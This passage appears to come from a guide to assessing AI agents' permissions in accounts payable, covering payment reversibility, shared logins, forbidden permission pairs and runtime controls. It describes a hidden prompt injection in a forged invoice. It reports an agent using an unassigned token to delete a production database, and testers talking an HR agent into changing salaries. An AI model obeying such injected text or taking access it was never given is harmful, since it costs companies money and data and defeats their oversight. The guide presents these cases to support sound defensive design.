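Two of the four permissions in that request are hard to classify. Changing a supplier's bank details looks like A5 because it edits one field in an internal file, much like the customer-record updates that Hsu and colleagues put in that class. But the change affects later payments, so treating it as A11 is safer. A purchase order is an external message, which makes it A7, but it can also create a contract, which none of the twelve classes covers. The assessor should therefore classify an action by its consequences, even if the software treats it as an edit or message.

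A draft can also be riskier than its class suggests. Judging by actions alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a read-only autonomous agent as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent considerably riskier, and their ratings for A1 and A2 exclude data leaks and theft.

Several agents can together carry out an action that none of them could alone. For example, one agent retrieves data, a second constructs a transaction and a third submits it. The same can happen with one agent and older software. If the manufacturer's accounting system automatically pays every posted invoice on its due date, an agent with permission only to post (A6) is in effect moving funds (A9). The assessor should trace each action to its last automatic consequence before deciding that it is reversible.

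### How long the company has, and who must agree

The table covers common finance and procurement actions. The payment rows describe US rules, and the accounting rows describe ordinary practice, which varies between companies. ACH, the Automated Clearing House, is the US network that carries payments between banks in batches.

| Action | Route back | Time limit | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
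| Draft | Edit or delete it | Until someone sends or posts it | Nobody |
| Journal entry in an open period | Reversing entry | Before the period closes and, for an invoice, before the payment run | Whoever normally approves entries |
| Posting in a closed period | Correct it in the current period, or reopen the old one | Much harder once the company has issued its accounts | Controller, and possibly the auditor |
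| Purchase order accepted by a supplier | Cancel or return under the contract | Whatever the contract allows | Supplier, unless the contract gives a right to cancel |
| Bank-detail change | Restore the old account number, which recovers no money already sent | Before the next payment to that supplier | Vendor master manager |
| Card payment | Refund, or a dispute through the card issuer | Set by the card network | Supplier, or whoever decides the dispute |
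| ACH payment | Reversal, for listed errors only | Five banking days after settlement | Receiving bank, which need not process it |
| Wire transfer | Cancellation, then a request | Free only until the company's bank accepts the order | Company's bank, and later the recipient's bank |
| Instant payment | Request for the money back | No right to cancel after acceptance | Receiving bank |
| Tax or regulatory filing | Amended filing, with the original still on record | Set by the authority | The authority may question or penalize the error |

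An entry is often easy to correct only until the next step in the process. A wrongly posted invoice can be fixed on Monday with a reversing entry, but if Tuesday's payment run includes it, the company also has to recover the money.

### When a payment becomes final

Of the three ways to send money between bank accounts, ACH gives the company the most time to correct a mistake, but only certain mistakes qualify. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, lists them in *Reversals and Enforcement*. The company may reverse a payment to a supplier if it was a duplicate, went to the wrong recipient, was for the wrong amount or was dated later than intended. Failing to fund a batch is not a valid reason to reverse it.

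Even a proper reversal can fail, because the receiving bank does not have to process it and may return it for insufficient funds, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). A reversal will therefore usually recover money from an honest supplier that still has it, but not from a thief who has emptied the account. The company's bank can also ask the receiving bank to return a payment. Since April 2025, the receiving bank has had to report the status of such a request within 10 banking days (start date from Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024*, 2024).

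Letting an agent send reversals carries its own risk. A willful or reckless breach of Nacha's rules counts as egregious if it involves at least 500 entries, or several entries totaling at least $500,000. At the manufacturer's average payment of $4,000, 125 payments would reach the dollar threshold. For the most serious class of violation, Nacha can impose a penalty of up to $500,000 per occurrence and direct the bank to suspend the company from sending payments. An agent that tries to correct its own errors with many improper reversals could make the problem much worse, so it should only draft reversals, not send them.

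Wires allow much less time. The Federal Reserve describes settlement on Fedwire, its wire service, as "immediate, final and irrevocable." Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have adopted, governs wire cancellations. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), lets a sender cancel without the bank's agreement only if the notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. After acceptance, canceling requires the bank's agreement unless the payment system's rules allow it without.

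Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the law adds a condition for cancelling it. The payment must have been unauthorized, duplicated an earlier one, gone to someone not entitled to it or exceeded the amount due. A correct payment for bearings ordered by mistake would not qualify. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the sender covers the bank's losses and legal fees from the attempt to cancel, whether or not it succeeds.

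LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019) describes a hacker who tricked a law firm into wiring $580,000 for a client that did not exist. The Pennsylvania court's decision depended partly on the rules for cancelling payment orders, which the article calls "quite bank-friendly."

If the company and its bank have agreed on a security procedure, a request to cancel a payment must pass it unless the bank agrees to waive it. The night engineer who can switch off the manufacturer's agent can prevent further payments, but may not have the access to the bank's system needed to try to cancel one already sent.

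Instant payments leave almost no time to stop a mistaken payment. The two US networks are FedNow, which the Federal Reserve runs, and RTP, which belongs to The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks. *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) lists both as irrevocable, open around the clock and limited to $10 million per payment. That limit offers little protection to a company whose average invoice is $4,000.

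On RTP, the sender's bank can ask for the money back for any reason. The receiving bank has 10 banking days to answer, or longer if it is investigating fraud, but it does not have to return any of the money (The Clearing House, *Payments Pulse*, 2023). Once it has answered, the sender's bank may not submit another request for the same payment.

The federal rules that Benton discusses do not cover the manufacturer's account, because they apply only to accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The dispute procedures for card payments also largely do not apply to instant payments, according to The Paypers' *US Faster Payments Council issues instant payments fraud guidance*.

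FedNow allows one kind of delay. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), a receiving bank can respond that it will take a payment without yet accepting or rejecting it. The target deadline for that decision is midnight Eastern time on the next business day. PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* reports that the extra time is meant for payments that a bank suspects have a fraudulent origin. The manufacturer cannot count on this delay, because the recipient's bank decides whether to use it.

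### When software places an order

A company generally cannot escape a contract by showing that no employee saw the order. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can also form one with a person. The provision comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted. Ordinary law still determines the contract's terms.

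In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one covers systems whose behavior is not fully predictable, including AI agents. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution.

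UNCITRAL also offers countries an optional exception that stops the other party from relying on an action the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders 20,000 bearings when the company normally buys 200. The supplier might well be expected to notice that a $400,000 order is a mistake. If the agent orders 400 for $8,000, the supplier has little reason to question the order, and the company probably has to buy them. The exception is therefore least useful for the small, plausible mistakes that a $10,000 limit lets through.

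The model law lets the parties choose their own procedure for attributing actions, so a company can deal with much of this by contract. The manufacturer and its regular suppliers could agree that an order from the agent does not bind it until a named buyer confirms the order. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* could be a starting point for the wording.

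### When to withhold execution

An assessor should recommend withholding execution autonomy for an action if any one of these four conditions holds:

- Nobody has tested a route back.
- The possible loss before detection exceeds a limit that the company has set in advance.
- The company has no independent way to check that the action is correct.
- The action has a legal effect on someone outside the company.

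The agent can still prepare the action, and a person then decides whether to carry it out.

Staff should test whether an agent's actions can be undone, even if a manual describes how. For posting, they should have the agent post a test invoice, reverse it and confirm that the supplier's balance and the budget return to the right figures. They should repeat the test after someone else has worked on the same invoice, as with the $400 credit. For payments, they should measure how long it takes to contact the bank and cancel an order it has not yet accepted. Hsu and colleagues expect more of agents at tier T4, including evidence that the system can halt dangerous actions, limit damage and preserve important data. If an agent sends instant payments, these safeguards can protect only money that has not yet been sent.

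The loss limit should depend on the worst plausible fault, since an average error rate can hide one bad setting that affects every transaction. A simple estimate is

L = v × t

where L is the possible loss, v is the value the agent can move per hour and t is the number of hours before someone notices and stops it. At 28 invoices an hour, the manufacturer's agent could move about $112,000 an hour. If the company set its limit at $50,000, someone would have to detect and stop a fault within 27 minutes, at any time of day or night. A payment run is harder still to contain, because all the money leaves at once. With two runs a week, each would total about $9 million.

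An independent check relies on a record that the agent did not create and cannot edit. The warehouse's count qualifies, but the agent's explanation of why an invoice is correct does not. A second model adds little if it reads the same forged letter as the first. For a change of bank details, the independent check is the usual phone call to the number on file.

The condition on legal effects is the most debatable, because it would stop an agent from ordering even a $50 box of gloves. A company can reasonably relax it for catalog goods if the supplier has agreed to a right to cancel and the company has tested that right. A person should still submit tax returns and other statements to the authorities, because an amended return does not remove the original.

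Under these conditions, the manufacturer's agent may post clean matches, provided the reversal test succeeds and staff still release the payments. It may not change bank details, because it cannot independently verify a letter requesting the change. It also may not release payments, because doing so would exceed any sensible loss limit. Purchase orders commit the company to suppliers, so the agent should draft them for a buyer to send.

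Sisodia (2026) reaches similar results with a grid. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* reviews research and public evidence on AI in finance from 2023 to October 2026. Its Decision Delegation Matrix combines consequence and reversibility on one axis and puts the strength of independent verification on the other. The examples in the last sentence of each cell are from the manufacturer.

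| | Weak independent verification | Strong independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Higher consequence, less reversible | People decide, and AI mainly finds and organizes information. Example: a bank-detail change requested by email. | AI may recommend or prepare the action, but a person must sign off. Example: payment of a matched invoice. |
| Lower consequence, more reversible | A person checks AI output before using it. Example: an account code for an unusual service invoice. | Selected actions run automatically, with fixed checks, limits, monitoring and rollback. Example: posting a clean match. |

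The grid shows that strong verification does not by itself justify automatic execution. Even if an invoice matches its order perfectly, a person should sign off on the payment because an undetected error would be hard to recover from.

Sisodia's grid is less helpful for actions that are irreversible but trivial, such as a $40 instant payment, or reversible but serious, such as a $2 million journal entry that could seriously distort the month's accounts. Neither has an obvious place on the grid, and an explicit loss limit handles both more easily. Sisodia presents the grid as a synthesis of existing evidence, not as a regulatory standard, and the paper does not test whether companies that follow the grid lose less money.

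### Creating a route back

Companies can often make an action safer by changing when it takes effect. Designing workflows so that irreversible actions wait until the reversible checks are complete is an unsolved problem in general, according to Tallam, but finance teams already have several ways to do this for invoices and purchases.

A payment hold keeps an approved payment in the company's own system for a set time. The manufacturer might hold payments to new or changed accounts for two business days and release others normally. The agent must not be able to shorten the hold or mark a new or changed account as established.

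A cancel window lets someone stop an action after the agent has started it. For example, scheduling a payment for the next day leaves time to cancel it before the bank accepts it. Purchase terms can also let the buyer cancel free of charge until the supplier ships the goods. A cancel window can prevent mistakes only if someone reviews the pending items before it closes.

With draft orders, the agent prepares the whole order, but the buyer sends it. This is somewhat slower. If a buyer takes two minutes to check each order, checking 300 orders a month would take 10 hours.

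Escrow places the money with a third party, which pays the supplier only when agreed conditions are met. It might suit a $200,000 machine from a new supplier but would be too slow and expensive for a $4,000 order of bearings. The release conditions need care, because an agent that can falsely confirm delivery can release the money.

Small batches limit how much a single fault can affect if staff check the first batch before releasing the rest. One of the manufacturer's payment runs would contain about 2,300 invoices. Staff could send the first 50, worth about $200,000, and compare them with the approved list. Sending 46 batches of 50 without that check would be no safer than sending a single run.

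A company has a limited right to reverse a duplicate payment made by ACH, but not one made by instant payment. It can therefore have the agent pay ordinary invoices by ACH and reserve instant payments for urgent cases that a person approves. It may lose some early-payment discounts, but it can estimate their value in advance and weigh it against the possible loss from duplicates it can't reverse.

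### A changed account, with and without a hold

Suppose the manufacturer had given its agent all four permissions. On a Tuesday morning, a criminal emails a letter, apparently from the bearing supplier, announcing a new bank account. Nine genuine invoices from that supplier, totaling $36,000, are due that day. The vendor master manager reviews a list of changed accounts at 9 a.m. every working day.

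| Time | No hold | 48-hour hold on changed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | The agent changes the account number | The agent changes the account number, and the hold begins |
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | The agent sends $36,000 by instant payment, which settles within seconds | The payment waits in the company's system |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The manager phones the supplier, which says it has not changed banks | The manager makes the same call and gets the same answer |
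| Wednesday, 9:30 a.m. | The company's bank asks for the money back | The manager restores the old account number and cancels the payment |
| Wednesday, 11 a.m. | The criminal has already moved the money | The treasurer pays the supplier, one day late |
| Result | A loss of up to $36,000, since the company will normally still owe the supplier | A short delay and one telephone call |

The manager does the same work with or without the hold, but the hold means the call comes before the payment. Paying by ACH might not have protected the company either. A reversal would have been allowed, but the receiving bank could have returned it because the account was empty.

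A 48-hour hold measured by the clock can end during a weekend. If the letter arrives at 10 a.m. on a Friday, the hold ends at 10 a.m. on Sunday. Instant payments work on Sundays, so the payment can go out before the manager sees the list on Monday. Counting two business days instead solves this problem.

The hold would be safer still if it lasted until someone confirmed the new account with the supplier. Otherwise, a criminal could send the letter a week before a large invoice falls due and wait for the hold to expire. If the manufacturer receives 100 genuine changes a month and each call takes 10 minutes, checking them all would take about 17 hours a month, which would cost much less than losing $36,000.

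### Companies already let software make irreversible payments

Payroll systems, loan repayments and automatic transfers between a company's own accounts all move money without someone approving each payment at the time. Some accounting systems also pay matched invoices automatically. A finance chief might fairly ask why an AI agent should face stricter rules when the bank treats its payments the same as any others.

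Existing automation usually works within a fixed mandate. A person has already approved the payees, and a formula determines the amount and date. Testers can expect the same input to produce the same result, and the wording of an email cannot make a payroll program add an employee. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) draws a similar contrast between rule-bound systems, which execute code or predefined strategies, and agents that interpret instructions and choose which tools to use. The manufacturer's agent reads documents from strangers, so an outsider can try to influence both the payee and the amount.

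Banks and other financial firms have also been cautious about full autonomy. Sisodia cites a 2024 survey by two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 55% of reported AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey is old by the standards of AI and did not focus on payments, so it is weak evidence about what would be safe now.

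The objection is right that whether a payment can be reversed does not depend on whether a language model made it. A conventional program that runs the same payment file twice can do just as much damage, so a company that has never tested its recovery from a duplicate payroll run has a problem with or without AI. In defining agent-to-agent finance, Gong similarly argues that the category may include a simple script that can move assets but excludes a highly autonomous chatbot that cannot create obligations.

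The comparison holds best if the agent does not control the payment. The manufacturer could let the agent match goods invoices while a conventional program pays them automatically. The program would pay only the amount supported by the order and the warehouse's count, and only to an account that a person had verified. It would also enforce payment caps and a cancel window. The agent could still make a bad match, but it could not invent a receipt or redirect the money. Once those limits were tested, the arrangement would resemble the automatic payments that many companies already accept.

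The same arrangement would be much weaker for service invoices because they have no warehouse count. The program could pay a consultant for hours they didn't work unless it also requires confirmation from the manager who received the work.

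## Shared credentials and broad access grants

The manufacturer can write a rule that its agent may not change bank details or release payments, but the accounting system does not enforce that rule. The system checks only which login is making a request and what that login may do, so an agent running under a login with wider rights can do whatever those rights allow. PYMNTS warns in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity.

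### How agents come to use someone else's login

Giving an agent its own login usually requires a request to IT, a decision about its role and sometimes another software license. A pilot team with a few weeks to process 500 invoices has little reason to wait. If a service account from an earlier project already connects to the accounting system, the agent can use it and start the same day. Or a clerk can sign in and let the agent work in the open session. In a blog post, *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, and that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user.

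A shared service account and an employee's login each weaken the same four controls.

| | Shared service account | Employee's login |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The log shows the account, but any program or person with the password could have made the entry | The log shows the employee, who may never have seen the entry |
| Revocation | Disabling the account stops every other program that uses it | Disabling the login stops the employee from working |
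| Segregation of duties | The account collects rights from several jobs, some of which conflict | An agent with two employees' logins can prepare an entry under one and approve it under the other |
| Limit on damage | Everything that any user of the account has ever needed | Everything the employee may do, but much faster |

When an agent uses an employee's login, that employee has to answer for entries they did not make, even though having a real person attached to the login can seem safer. When the employee leaves, IT either disables the login, which stops the agent, or keeps a former employee's access open because the agent depends on it.

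### How common borrowed logins are

The most detailed figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good security practice. It surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, and Baron (2026) reports the results in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

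When asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action, 52% of respondents chose an application or workload identity, meaning a login for a program. A shared or generic service account was chosen by 43%, a dedicated identity for the agent by 36% and a human user's identity by 31%, while 12% were unsure. These add up to 174%, so many respondents evidently gave more than one answer. The 43% is therefore the share of organizations that put at least some agents on shared accounts, and the share of agents on such accounts could be much lower.

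Two of the report's headline claims go further than its data. The first is that most agents do not operate as distinct identities, but the question counted organizations, not agents, and a workload identity may well belong to a single agent. The second is that 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Only 32% said they could do so "very clearly," but the remaining 68% would include any that could do so fairly clearly. These differences matter because Aembit benefits from alarming numbers.

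Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's own permissions typically determine what it can reach, while 23% said it depends on the permissions of the person making the request. About half (52%) said agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for a person or another system. Most (74%) agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, although only 21% agreed strongly. These figures don't measure finance teams directly, and 18% of respondents said their organizations use no agents.

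### Access that outlives the pilot

Pilot teams grant broad access because they do not yet know which rights the agent will need. No one is responsible for narrowing it later, and removing a right might break something, while keeping it causes no visible problems.

Other surveys suggest that many companies have no routine for this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), a release on a survey with the vendor Oasis Security, reports that 78% of organizations lacked policies for creating AI identities. A later Cloud Security Alliance survey, with the vendor Token Security, found that companies often retire agents poorly and that 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about. Until a company discovers such an agent, it cannot withdraw the agent's access.

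At the invented manufacturer, the pilot ran under a service account called AP-LINK. IT created the account three years ago to copy supplier records from an acquired business, so it could create and edit suppliers. A year later, a developer reused it for the program that sends payment files to the bank and added the right to release payments. For the pilot, the project team gave it a standard purchasing role so that the agent could read orders, but that role also lets a user create orders and record deliveries. Each addition made sense to the person who made it, but nobody reviewed the account's combined permissions.

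The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a similar scenario. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity made every change. Security specialists call an agent used this way a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can direct.

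### A deleted database

In April 2026, an overly broad credential made an AI agent's mistake much worse. A coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a software startup, in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system used for testing. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched the code and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the volume, which held the company's production database, and caused a 30-hour crisis for PocketOS and its customers.

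In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The token had the widest access Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a direct request using the token took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

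The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. The database entry describes every token of this type as having blanket permissions. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Most of these limit which workspace or project a user can reach, so one for the production project might still have allowed the deletion. Credentials also need limits on the actions they permit.

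The agent also used a credential that nobody had assigned to it. A review of its assigned rights would not have revealed this, so an assessor should look for stored passwords and tokens in every folder, mailbox and code repository the agent can read.

### A safer arrangement, step by step

The company should first give each agent its own identity and keys, and record its purpose and owner in a register. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from that register. In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) call for a separate identity for each running copy of an agent. If the manufacturer runs five copies at month-end, it can then stop a faulty one and leave the other four working. Test copies also need their own identities, so they cannot post to the live ledger.

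At least one company, the financial technology firm Zafin, works roughly this way. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Zafin employees, reports that the company gives agents identities in the same directory as its staff and allows no shared or anonymous agent accounts. Zafin's agents write software, so the case shows that the arrangement is practical but not how well it would work in accounts payable.

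Next, the credential should name the person or process that the agent is acting for. If a clerk asks the agent to code an invoice, the agent acts for that clerk. If it posts clean matches overnight, it acts for the accounts payable process, whose owner is the accounts payable manager. When an agent acts for a person, a safe rule is to allow only what both of them may do:

allowed rights = agent's rights ∩ person's rights

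Without this rule, a planner who is not allowed to post invoices could ask the agent to post one. The rule does not help with emails from outsiders, because the agent processes those on the company's behalf.

Credentials should also expire soon after the task. NIST points out that a static key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. In Baron's survey, 20% of respondents said their agents' credentials change continuously or with each use, 9% said rarely or never, and 33% did not know. For the $4,000 bearings invoice, the agent might receive a token that allows one posting, for that supplier and amount, within the next ten minutes. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting limited access without sharing a password, has an extension that supports this level of detail. Another extension ties a token to the program that requested it, so a stolen copy is much less useful.

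Gong and colleagues apply the same idea to payments. Their agent has no standing authority to make payments. Instead, a separate program issues a single-use authorization for one exact transaction. In tests, their prototype rejected all four attempts to reuse an authorization and all eight attempts to substitute a different recipient or payment route. The researchers scripted these attacks and did not use a live language model, so the tests show only that the mechanism works as designed.

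An agent's permission to read records should be separate from its permission to change them. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, reports that during an internal security test in 2025, staff at ServiceNow, a business software company, talked an HR agent meant for routine requests into changing employees' salaries. If the agent's login had only allowed it to read salary records, the change would have failed whatever the testers typed. Similarly, the manufacturer's agent may need to see a supplier's bank details to spot a suspicious invoice, but it does not need to edit them.

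Separating these rights prevents only some losses. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report, in which a financial services company used an agent to reconcile ledger entries and gave it both read and write access to the billing databases. After reaching a corrupted record, the agent disrupted live transactions and made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. Read-only access would have protected the billing data from changes, but it would not have prevented the charges.

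The last step is to keep passwords, keys and tokens out of the text the model processes. The model requests an action, such as posting an invoice, and the software around it attaches the credential. The model then has no credential to reveal in an email, even if an attacker uses prompt injection to request one. In Baron's survey, 81% of respondents agreed that a manipulated prompt could make an agent reveal credentials, though this measures concern rather than how often such leaks happen.

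Of the same respondents, 40% estimated that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's credentials takes three days or less, 20% said four to ten days, and 7% said more than ten. The rest were unsure. Even two weeks of an engineer's time would be a small expense for a process that handles $80 million a month.

### What NIST has and has not produced

NIST is working on this problem but has not yet published a practice guide. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), a concept paper, proposes a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. It covers how to identify agents, grant them access, link them to the people they act for and record their actions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity center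 has since released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI" for AI). If a vendor describes its agent's identity controls as "NIST compliant," the assessor should ask which document the vendor means.

The project's three suggested uses are office work, security and software development, with no mention of paying suppliers. Booth and colleagues also ask how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Least privilege is probably easier to apply in accounts payable than in software development, because the company already knows the steps. It can give the agent rights for a fixed list of tasks and have it pass anything else to a clerk. Clerks may receive more cases at first, but the refused requests will show whether the list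 is incomplete or the agent is attempting things it shouldn't.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious, advising organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out releasing payments and arguably posting invoices.

### When the accounting system is too old

Many accounting systems predate these standards. Some accept only a username and a password that works until someone changes it. Others have roles so broad that anyone who can read purchase orders can also create them. Some have no way to record that one user acted for another.

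Even then, the company can usually create an ordinary login for the agent alone, give it the narrowest role available and keep the password in a vault that only the agent's surrounding software can open. Staff can then once again tell which actions were the agent's, and can disable it without stopping anything else. The agent's rights still cannot be narrower than the narrowest role the system offers.

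A gateway can restrict an agent to specific actions in the accounting system. It is a small conventional program that sits between the two and keeps the system's password from the agent. The agent sends it a short-lived token and a request from a fixed list, such as "read order" or "post invoice." If the list contains no request to change bank details, the agent cannot change them, even if the gateway's login could. The gateway should write the agent's identity and a task number into a reference field on each entry, because the system's log will show only the gateway's login.

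Some tasks can be done more cheaply without giving the agent direct access to the live database. The agent can read orders and receipts from a nightly copy, although it will miss any deliveries recorded since the copy was made. It can also save its proposed entries in a file for a clerk to check and load.

A gateway is useful only if the agent cannot get around it. The assessor should try to connect to the accounting system directly from the agent's server, and the attempt should fail. The gateway's password is the most valuable credential in this setup, so the people who maintain the agent should not have access to it.

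### Reviewing the manufacturer's pilot account

To review AP-LINK, the assessor lists all its rights and compares them with the tasks in the manufacturer's narrower claim, which covers reading, matching and posting invoices and proposing payments.

| Right that AP-LINK holds | How it got the right | Task that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Pilot | Reading invoices |
| Send email from that mailbox | Pilot, in the same role as reading | None |
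| Read purchase orders and receipts | Pilot | Matching |
| Create and change purchase orders | Pilot, in the standard purchasing role | None |
| Record goods receipts | Pilot, in the standard purchasing role | None |
| Read supplier records | Supplier transfer | Checking the supplier |
| Create and edit suppliers, including bank details | Supplier transfer | None |
| Post invoices of any amount | Pilot | Posting, but only up to $10,000 |
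| Propose payments | Pilot | Proposing payment |
| Release payments | Bank file program | None |
| Change the match tolerance | Vendor's consultant, during the pilot | None |

The agent needs only five of the eleven rights, one of them with a lower limit. The manufacturer should create a new login with those five and then change AP-LINK's password so the agent can no longer log in as AP-LINK. Removing rights from AP-LINK could stop the bank file program, which still depends on it.

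The six unnecessary rights are most dangerous when combined. Finance teams keep a list of pairs of rights that no single login may hold together.

| Forbidden pair | What one login could do |
|---|---|
| Change bank details and release payment | Redirect a genuine payment to another account |
| Raise order and confirm receipt | Make the company pay for goods that never arrived |
| Create supplier and post invoice | Record a debt to a business that does not exist |
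| Post invoice and release payment | Invent a debt and pay it |
| Change match tolerance and post invoice | Post an overcharge as a clean match |

AP-LINK holds all five pairs. Being able to both raise orders and confirm receipts is a particular problem because it defeats the three-way match. If one login orders 200 bearings and records their arrival, a $4,000 invoice for them will match even if they never arrived, and only someone who looks in the warehouse will notice. AP-LINK removes the warehouse's count, which was the only check on goods that the manufacturer's original request left outside the agent's control.

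The new login holds none of these pairs. But the manufacturer originally requested one agent that can change bank details, post invoices and release payments. That agent would hold two of the pairs, however well its login was managed.

### Forbidden pairs across several agents

Dividing the work among several agents can hide a forbidden pair. Suppose the manufacturer used three agents, each with its own login.

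| Agent | Its own rights | Agents it can direct | Rights in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Read the mailbox | Supplier and payment | Read the mailbox, change bank details, release payments |
| Supplier | Change bank details | None | Change bank details |
| Payment | Release payments | None | Release payments |

An assessor who checks each login separately will find nothing wrong, even though the intake agent could forward a letter about a supplier's new bank account to the supplier agent and then ask the payment agent to pay that supplier. A criminal might be able to start this sequence by emailing the right letter.

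The solution is to count the rights of every agent that another agent can direct:

E(a) = R(a) ∪ E(b₁) ∪ E(b₂) ∪ …

Here R(a) is the set of rights that agent a holds itself, b₁, b₂ and so on are the agents it can direct, and E(a) is the set of rights it has in effect. No E(a) should contain a forbidden pair. This test is deliberately strict. If the payment agent refuses any request that lacks independent approval, the intake agent cannot release payments, but the company should have to demonstrate that refusal before the assessor removes the right to release payments from the intake agent's set.

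The assessor should apply the same test to people, because a developer who can edit the instructions for both the supplier and payment agents effectively has both agents' permissions.

The formula still doesn't cover agents that never communicate. On Tuesday the supplier agent might accept a forged letter giving a new bank account, and on Friday the payment agent might pay that account in its scheduled run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest giving agents distinct roles, putting time limits on delegation and, when the stakes are high, requiring a person's approval as well as agreement among agents. The simplest approach for the pairs in the table is to leave at least one half of each pair with a person.

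### Evidence to demand

To verify that an agent's access is narrow, the assessor should watch an administrator export the agent's entitlements, meaning its complete list of rights, because a policy document or system diagram cannot prove it. The export should cover the accounting system, bank portal, email and file storage, and break each role down into individual rights. Any right outside the written claim disproves that claim. A forbidden pair of rights or a shared login should block the move to production.

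The company should also run a revocation drill, in which staff cut off the agent's access and measure how long it takes, rather than rely on their confidence that they could do it quickly. In Baron's survey, 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke an agent's access, 35% were moderately confident, and 7% reported having no clear way to do it.

The time taken to stop an agent should be measured until the accounting system rejects its requests, which may be long after someone disables its login. In a hypothetical drill at the manufacturer, the supervisor asks for a stop at 10:00 and an engineer disables the agent's login at 10:06. But the agent received a one-hour token at 10:05, and the accounting system accepts it until 11:05. At $112,000 an hour, the agent could post about $121,000 of invoices after the order to stop. With ten-minute tokens, it would lose access by 10:15, after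 posting about $28,000. If the company's loss limit is $50,000, the agent can run for 27 minutes in total after a fault begins, which leaves 12 minutes to notice the fault and order the stop.

Finally, the assessor should pick a posted invoice from the ledger, not from the agent's own records, so that the project team cannot choose an easy example. The assessor should then ask finance to trace the invoice to one agent and to the person or process the agent was acting for. For the pilot's 500 invoices, the trace ends at AP-LINK. Anyone who knew its password could have corrected an entry during the pilot, and the log would look the same as if the agent had got the entry right.

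## Checks between the agent's decision and its execution

The manufacturer's new login lets its agent post any invoice up to $10,000, including a fake one. Narrow access limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but it does not catch a bad posting of a permitted kind. Catching one requires a runtime control, a check outside the model that examines each action as the agent attempts it and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person.

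### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a control

Companies often try to restrict an agent's actions through its prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task. A manufacturer's prompt might include the sentence "Never change a supplier's bank details." Suppose a criminal emails the manufacturer an invoice that appears to come from its bearing supplier. The file contains an instruction, invisible to a clerk, to update the supplier's account number before payment. The agent processes everything in the file, including this hidden instruction, which is known as a prompt injection.

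The model receives both the company's rule and the criminal's text as part of its input. Developers train models to favor the company's instructions, which helps but doesn't guarantee that they will. Gong and colleagues argue that telling a model to follow a policy cannot make the policy binding if the model controls the route to execution. Once the hidden text has misled the model, the rule in the prompt no longer protects the company.

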